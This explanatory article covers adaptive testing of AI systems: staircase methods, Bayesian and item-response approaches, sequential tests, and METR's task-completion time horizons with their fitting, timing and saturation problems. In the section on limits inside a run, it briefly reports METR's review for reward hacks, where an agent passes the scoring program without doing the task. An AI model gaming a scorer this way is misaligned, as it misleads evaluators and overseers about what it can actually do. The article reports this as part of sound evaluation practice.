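Other rules settle at higher pass rates. Levitt's *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (1971) describes one that makes the task harder after two successes in a row and easier after any failure. If the pass rate is p, the chance of two successes in a row is p², so moves up and down are equally likely when p² = 1/2, or p = 70.7%. Requiring three successes in a row raises this to 79.4%, and requiring four raises it to 84.1%. Settling at 95% would require 13 or 14, which would make the staircase very slow.

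Unequal steps can also set the target pass rate. For a target of p, the step down after an error must be p/(1 − p) times the step up after a correct answer, so that the average move at that pass rate is zero. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026) used a step down twice as large as the step up, which targets a pass rate of two thirds. A 95% target would require a step down 19 times as large as the step up.

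Lilljebjörn and colleagues point out that an earlier study of acceleration in a real car used the 50% rule on a two-option question, where guessing alone reaches 50%, so its estimates may describe differences that participants could not reliably feel.

### A run of ten trials

Here is a short run of the simple staircase, starting at level 6.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
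| Level | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Result | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The run changes direction at levels 8, 6, 9 and 7. These changes are called *reversals*, and the average of their levels, 7.5, is the usual estimate of the 50% level. The pass rates are consistent with this estimate, at 3 of 4 on level 7 and 1 of 3 on level 8. The overall pass rate, 6 of 10, does not measure ability, because the staircase keeps that rate near one half for both strong and weak systems.

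Levitt recommends at least six or eight reversals, so this run is too short to rely on. A test that ends at the first failure is a staircase stopped at its first reversal. Levitt warns that an estimate from such a test can be badly biased, and that the size of the bias depends on the step size and the starting level.

A slip harms a staircase much less than it harms a climb. The earlier model fails 2% of tasks up to level 300 and all tasks beyond it. When it slips, the staircase drops one level and a success on the next trial usually brings it back, so the slip uses up two trials. Getting to level 300 in steps of one would still take hundreds of trials, so testers usually begin with large steps and shrink them. In one scheme Levitt describes, a first step twice the best size loses about a quarter of the efficiency, while a first step half the best size loses nearly all of it.

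Kemp, Tarlao and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an auditory static distractor*, used the 70.7% rule to measure an upper limit, much as a difficulty ladder does. Listeners judged which way a sound was circling them, and the sound sped up after two correct answers and slowed down after an error. The step size halved after the third and fifth reversals. Each staircase ended after 12 reversals or 60 trials, and the last four reversals gave the estimate. The researchers had to discard three staircases from one participant because repeated errors had driven the requested speed below zero. A difficulty ladder likewise needs enough easy levels that repeated errors don't push it below its lowest one.

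### Short runs and frequent slips

*Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) simulated staircases for a person whose true threshold was 10. Smaller values were harder, so an estimate above 10 made the person look less able than they were.

| Successes before a harder trial | Reversals | Slip rate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 0% | 14.1 |
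| 2 | 100 | 0% | 10.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 5% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 16.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0% | 10.3 |

The short runs were probably far off because they started at 30 and moved in small steps. Doubling the step size brought the 20-reversal estimate down from 14.1 to 12.0. Waiting for three successes also helped, but it took an average of 146 trials instead of 67.

In a staircase test with 15 people per group, a group that slipped on 10% of trials would typically have a significantly different measured threshold from a group that never slipped, even if their true thresholds were the same. Slips can therefore create false differences between models or languages, even though a staircase doesn't stop at the first slip.

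A tester can check an estimate by running new trials at the estimated level. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* reports such a check with a target of 70% correct. Participants got 84% right at the threshold from a classic staircase and 85% at the threshold from a classic test with fixed levels, so the fault wasn't limited to staircases.

### Bayesian staircases

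An ordinary staircase chooses the next level from the last few answers, while a Bayesian one uses all of them. The tester lists the possible threshold levels, gives each a starting probability and assumes a shape for the success curve. After each trial, the tester multiplies each level's probability by the chance of that result if that level were the true threshold, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

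The best-known method of this kind is QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983. King-Smith et al. (1994) explain that such methods run each trial at the currently most likely threshold and take the most likely value after the last trial as the estimate.

Suppose the threshold is at first equally likely to be any level from 5 to 9, and the chance of passing level x is 1/(1 + e^(x − threshold)).

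| After | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no trials | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| a pass at level 7 | 5% | 11% | 20% | 29% | 35% |
| a failure at level 9 | 7% | 14% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| a failure at level 8 | 11% | 22% | 31% | 26% | 11% |

The next trial would be at level 7. The three answers so far have ruled nothing out, but each has moved the test to a more useful level. Watson's *QUEST+* extends the method to estimate the slope of the curve and the slip rate as well.

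According to *Bayesian adaptive estimation of arbitrary points on a psychometric function*, these methods give unbiased estimates only when the assumed curve matches the true one.

*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be when a method wrongly assumes that performance rises steadily with the strength of the stimulus. The simulated tests had 60 to 120 trials. When performance did rise steadily, the Bayesian methods had a median bias below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for fixed levels. In other simulations, performance rose and then fell, as it can in depth perception, where differences between the two eyes' images can be too small or too large to use. In those simulations, every method that assumed a steady rise had a median bias above 4,000%.

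Allowing the assumed curve to fall after rising brought the bias below 5%. When performance did rise steadily, the extra flexibility did not worsen the results of the two best methods at 120 trials. A ladder for AI systems would need similar flexibility if accuracy fell and then recovered, as it did when Qwen 2.5 32B counted words. The tester would first have to know that such recoveries happen.

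### Choosing the most informative item

Many adaptive tests choose from a bank of separate questions, or items, instead of moving along a ladder. They rely on an item response model and on difficulties that the testers have measured beforehand. In the Rasch model, the chance of passing an item is p = 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)), where θ is ability and β is the item's difficulty. The item gives p(1 − p) units of information. The test estimates θ, picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate, and uses the answer to update the estimate. It repeats this until the standard error, roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, is small enough.

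Under the Rasch model, an item provides at most 0.25 units of information about ability. A standard error of 0.316 logits requires 10 units, so the test needs at least 40 items. It would need 51 if every item were one logit too easy or too hard, and about 220 if every item were three logits off. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

In *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models this way. They used a bank of 2,815 medical exam questions, whose difficulties were based on answers from more than 40,000 students in China. Reaching a standard error of 0.316, where the test stopped, took an average of 37 questions. This is slightly fewer than 40 because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than the Rasch model assumes, and because the estimate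 started from an assumed spread of abilities.

The adaptive scores correlated at 0.988 with scores from the full bank, and average token use per model fell from 1.77 million to about 30,000. Much of that saving comes simply from asking fewer questions. In simulations, adaptive selection needed 58 questions and random selection needed 89 to reach the same standard error.

The adaptive test also ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, a closer match than expected from its precision. Neighbouring models were only 0.08 apart on average, about a quarter of the standard error, so repeating the test would probably swap some of them.

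The question bank was too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 needed 73 questions and got 66 right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only 23. o1's estimated ability was above 2.2, but the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, so the bank had no question that o1 would be expected to fail half the time.

### When to stop an adaptive test

The standard-error rule is the most common, but there are two main alternatives. A minimum-information rule ends the test when no remaining item would add enough information. A change rule ends it when the latest answer barely changes the estimate.

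| Rule | Where the bank has many suitable items | Where it has few |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | Stops fairly soon, at the chosen precision | Runs on, so it needs a maximum length |
| Minimum information | Runs long, because useful items remain | Stops after a few items with a rough estimate |
| Change in the estimate | Stops fairly soon | Can stop far too early |

The change rule fails because an expected answer moves the estimate very little, even when the estimate is still imprecise. In the Rasch model, a pass moves the estimate by about (1 − p) times the square of the standard error, where p is the predicted chance of a pass. When p is 50%, the standard error must fall to 0.316 before a pass moves the estimate by only 0.05. When p is 95%, a pass moves it by only 0.05 even with a standard error of 1. A strong model that passes a few easy items could therefore end the test before the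 tester has learned much about its ability.

The standard-error rule does better in simulations, for much the same reasons. Without a minimum number of items, the other two rules sometimes end the test before there is a usable estimate.

The standard error can be misleading too. When Zheng and colleagues simulated a test that stopped at a standard error of 0.5, the typical error was 0.72. Many of the simulated test-takers had abilities far outside the range of the questions, so the starting assumption probably pulled their estimates towards the average.

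### Testing whether ability is above a line

Sometimes the tester doesn't need to know how high a system can go, only whether it is good enough at one level. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* answers that question with as few trials as possible. The tester picks two pass rates, one clearly good enough and one clearly too low, and after each trial calculates

ln(probability of the results at the higher rate / probability of the results at the lower rate).

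If the tester accepts an error rate of α in both directions, the test ends when this number reaches ln((1 − α)/α) or falls to minus that value. For example, if the two pass rates are 95% and 80% and α is 5%, the limits are ±2.94. Each pass adds ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17, and each failure subtracts ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, so one failure cancels about eight passes. Eighteen passes in a row are enough to accept the system, and three failures in the first ten trials are enough to reject it.

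A system with a true pass rate of 95% needs about 30 trials on average, and one with a rate of 80% needs about 22. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 50. The saving disappears for a system at 90%, which needs nearly 50 trials on average and sometimes many more.

The same calculation works for ability in an item response model, with two values of θ replacing the two pass rates. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, call the range between these values the "indifference region", because neither verdict would be a serious mistake there. They warn that testers often cap the number of items but keep Wald's limits, which can make the true error rates much higher than intended. They propose calculating new limits for the capped test, by simulation if necessary.

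Wald's test can also be used to decide when a staircase changes level. Levitt describes a method in which the tester stays at one level until the test shows that the pass rate is too high or too low, then moves to a harder or easier one.

### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

A fixed bank of items eventually becomes too easy for new models, as o1's results suggest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a test that makes new items when it runs out of suitable ones. It covers four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with constraints, and keeping to a correct answer under pressure from the user.

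Each item combines a plain request with "skills" that make it harder, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. Nine open-weight reference models attempted each item 40 times. The researchers kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 per behaviour. They then used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulties of these *anchor items*, which fix the scale.

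A new model first takes an adaptive test of anchor items. If its estimated ability is outside the range of the reference models, a search program looks for items that it passes about half the time. The program tries combinations of requests and skills, adding skills when the model passes too easily and removing them when it fails too often. The reward for each item is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the observed pass rate, and the program more often reuses requests and skills that have produced high rewards. The reference models then attempt the new items, which places the new items on the existing scale.

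The scale was fairly stable when the researchers left out one reference model at a time, and no model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082 logits. The search also found harder items for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. But the Rasch model predicted individual pass rates poorly, with typical errors of 14 to 34 percentage points, compared with about 8 from chance alone. A single ability number for each model and a single difficulty number for each item leave out much of what determines whether a model passes.

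Wang and colleagues then tested five models from other families. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour, the model was outside the reference range. They report the full search for six of these seven combinations. The table compares estimates from all the anchor items with estimates from only those the adaptive test chose.

| Model and behaviour | All anchors | Adaptive choice | All anchors plus new items | Adaptive choice plus new items |
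|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmless requests | −2.20 | −1.81 | −2.22 | −2.34 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, constraints | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, user pressure | 3.13 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

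The new items brought the two estimates clearly closer in four cases, most of all for Falcon on harmful requests. They made almost no difference for phi-4, and in the constraints case the gap widened from 0.10 to 0.23. The reported standard errors after the search were 0.02 to 0.05, far smaller than most of the remaining gaps. These standard errors account for chance in the answers but not for errors in the item difficulties or the Rasch model.

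### What adaptive methods need

Measuring the difficulties takes many trials. For harmful requests alone, running nine models 40 times on each of the 293 anchor items takes more than 105,000 trials, not counting the items that the researchers discarded. Placing 50 new items on the scale takes another 18,000. This is worthwhile for a bank that many testers will reuse, but not for measuring one model once. A staircase on a ladder avoids these trials because it needs only the order of the levels.

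The levels have to be in the right order, though. Levitt considers only one assumption essential to a staircase, that success changes steadily with level. If a model does badly at level 8 but well at levels 9 to 20, a staircase that moves one level at a time can stay stuck around level 8.

A staircase also keeps returning to the same few levels, so it needs many different tasks at each one. The Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle per level, so a staircase that moved between 8 and 9 disks would mostly repeat two puzzles, and its estimate would depend on how the model handles those two.

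The levels in an adaptive test depend only on recorded answers, so a tester can still use maximum likelihood to fit a success curve or a two-regime model. But the record contains little evidence about easy tasks. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can pass complex questions and still miss basic, safety-critical ones, and suggest adding a compulsory set of basic questions. Witton and colleagues similarly discuss adding occasional very easy trials to staircases, to measure the slip rate without affecting the next level. Rare slips still take many such trials to find. A model that slips on 2% of easy tasks has a 13% chance of completing 100 of them without a slip.

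## Difficulty measured in human working time

A puzzle has a natural size, such as its number of disks, but the jobs people give to AI agents have no common unit of size. METR measures each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, and it is probably the best-known threshold score for AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for both 50% and 80% success.

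A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Fitting the curve

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent gets about six runs at each task, whatever happened on the others, so no failure ends the test. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail, and METR then fits a logistic curve to all the results:

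chance of success on a task of length t = 1/(1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h))).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is h divided by 2^(1.39/β), because an 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

Suppose an agent tries 40 tasks once each, ten at each of four lengths.

| Human time | Tasks solved | Chance on the fitted curve |
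|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 10 | 66% |
| 4 hours | 4 of 10 | 34% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 12% |

The best fit has a β of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. The agent solved a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon and failed one that takes a person 15 minutes. A tester who worked up from the shortest tasks and stopped at the first failure would not have got past the 15-minute tasks.

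The real fit also weights the tasks. According to METR (2026), they belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so the fit divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as one that is the only task in its family.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve therefore can't show how likely it is to succeed at a particular two-hour job.

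The curve also gives poor estimates of the horizon at very high success rates. In the example, it would put the 99% horizon at about one minute, although the shortest task takes 15 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### How long a task takes a person

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. Each task typically has about four attempts, but for 29% of the tasks METR had too few valid timings and used a time given by an expert instead, as Nguyen and Fithian report.

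METR's contractors start without knowing the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who works on the code every day. The best engineers at AI companies would also be faster than these contractors. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

The treatment of failed human attempts makes a larger difference. METR leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after eight hours because a task is too hard, their time is censored, meaning that the task would have taken them at least eight hours. Suppose two other people finished the same task in two and four hours. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours. Counting the failed attempt as eight hours raises the mean to 4 hours, which is still a lower bound.

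ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to take failed human attempts into account, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR is right to ignore those attempts if people failed mostly because of technical trouble, but its horizons are too low if people mostly found the tasks too hard.

METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. When the same reanalysis included their uncertainty, the confidence intervals became only 14% wider, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction on every task would not cancel out, and if they were as large as the typical difference between people, they would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of two hours could then be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

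### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data by replacing the formula's straight line with a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The spline could rise at different rates but could not fall, and all the AIs shared the same one. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes.

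A flat stretch of the curve makes the horizon very sensitive to small differences in ability. If difficulty were exactly the same from 2 to 30 minutes, an AI that passed 52% of the tasks in that range would have a horizon of at least 30 minutes, and one that passed 48% would have a horizon of at most 2 minutes, so a difference of four percentage points would change the horizon at least fifteenfold. The real curve isn't completely flat, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

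A more flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as well, so the researchers divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and tested their predictions on the fifth. They tried two versions, one with only the spline and one that also estimates how hard each task is for its length. Both had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs are outside METR's original 95% intervals.

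The flat stretch may also help explain why the horizon estimates for some older models changed so much when METR revised its tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 56 minutes to 60.

Outside software, human time can be a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian mention METR's own attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos, where the time a person needed had little to do with whether an AI succeeded. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A tester can still calculate a 50% horizon in such cases, but a longer horizon would be little guide to which tasks the AI can do.

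### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

Testers can always make the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding a disk, but writing and timing a new 20-hour software task takes a great deal of work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Those few tasks had a large influence on the models' measured horizons. Their topics were also public, so a company could have trained a model on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

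The problem gets worse once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks. Suppose a stronger agent takes the 40-task test from earlier. It solves all the 15-minute and one-hour tasks and 9 of the 10 four-hour tasks. Its horizon then depends heavily on how many of the 10 longest tasks it solves.

| 16-hour tasks solved | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 20 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 29 hours |
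| 8 of 10 | 52 hours |

One more success on a 16-hour task nearly doubles the horizon, from 29 hours to 52. For the weaker agent, one more success on a four-hour task would raise the horizon only from 2 hours to about 2.4. All three figures in the table are extrapolations, because the test has no tasks longer than 16 hours. They depend on success continuing to fall along the same curve, which nobody has checked at those lengths. Treating them as censored scores of "more than 16 hours" would be safer.

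Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's data that take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and says it is very hard to distinguish levels of capability in this range.

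In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", although it had just been enlarged. By May, the time-horizon page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval around a horizon estimate. The January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, with a revised horizon of 5.3 hours and an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. But people had completed only 5 of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and METR used estimated times for the other 26. The interval reflects how much the horizon would vary with a different selection of tasks and runs, but not possible errors in the estimated times.

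### Limits inside a run

Each run has a token limit and a time limit, and either can end it early, just as a reply limit can on a puzzle. These limits are likely to matter most on long tasks. Suppose the agent in the table above solved seven of the 16-hour tasks and failed three, and one of the failed runs would have succeeded with more tokens. The token limit would then have lowered the measured horizon from 52 hours to 29.

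After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also looks for *reward hacks*, where an agent passes the scoring program without doing the task. Software and language models flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before deciding the score. The review is slow but necessary, because a single false pass on one of the suite's hardest tasks can move the horizon as much as a genuine one.

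The software that runs the agent and gives it tools can also affect the result. When METR switched systems, it compared the old and new ones on the same tasks. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old system to 78 with the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences are well within the intervals, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher across the tasks with the old system. On the enlarged suite, the differences almost disappeared for the three models that METR tested on both systems.

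### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR replaced its chart with the results from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks, along with more open-ended ones.

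*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably the 50% horizon, so the models aren't necessarily reliable on such tasks.

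A working week is about 40 hours, but the longest task in the previous suite took 30, so the old tasks could have produced this figure only by extrapolation. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the figure would rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 in about six months, so the new result is consistent with the old ones. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because 40 hours was already inside Opus 4.6's interval.

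Longer tasks allow a test to measure more capable systems, but they again raise the question of whether human working time ranks tasks correctly by difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason in advance to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same on longer tasks. It could have another flat stretch, where horizons rise quickly with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where horizons barely move despite real progress. They add that a model that assumes a linear relationship can't detect either.

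It is also unclear whether very long tasks are single tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. Cotra suspects that many month-long software projects are partly like this. Debugging a failing test is hard to share out, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month's work into parts and write down how they fit together. If AI agents can do the same, those that reliably complete tasks of about 80 hours might be able to make progress on projects of any size.

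Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a large project cleanly is itself difficult. A METR colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a project that splits easily would be much shorter than its total hours suggest.

The update also included work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit METR's earlier finding that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than only by an automatic test. A horizon of one working week on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of research.

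### Which results hold up

The rapid growth in time horizons is much better established than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same, as does the doubling time.

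An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR's stronger contractors may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short for a typical professional. Suppose the recorded times are correct for 10-minute tasks but half the true value for tasks recorded as 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. Progress from 10 minutes to 16 hours then looks like 6.6 doublings when it is really 7.6, so the true doubling time is 13% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

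The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks and the period. METR originally estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the enlarged one. For models released since 2024, the enlarged suite gave 89 days. The 3.6 months reported in November is about 110 days, which falls between the enlarged suite's two figures, so it isn't clear evidence that progress sped up during 2026. Even with a doubling time of seven months, horizons more than triple each year, and at 3.6 months they grow tenfold.

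Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend either. Their second version estimates each AI's general ability on the tasks, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly match METR's horizons, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. That is reassuring about the trend, but it weakens the method's main attraction, which is that readers can understand the units.

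The shape of the curve seems to matter little for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of maths and programming problems and compared it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two produced closely matching rankings and similar horizons.

The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon. The full title of *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes METR's 80% horizons as "an order of magnitude off". Estimates can differ widely because "80% horizon" has more than one reasonable meaning. In the 40-task example, the agent has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen 28-minute task. But if most of its failures come from a few tasks that are unusually hard for their length, it could solve a typical task of nearly two hours more than 80% of the time.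 Someone choosing an agent for a mixed workload needs the 28-minute figure.

Forecasts are even less reliable. The same analysis fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and all four matched past results about equally well but gave very different predictions. Better human timings would make the existing data points more accurate, but they couldn't show which curve the next models will follow.
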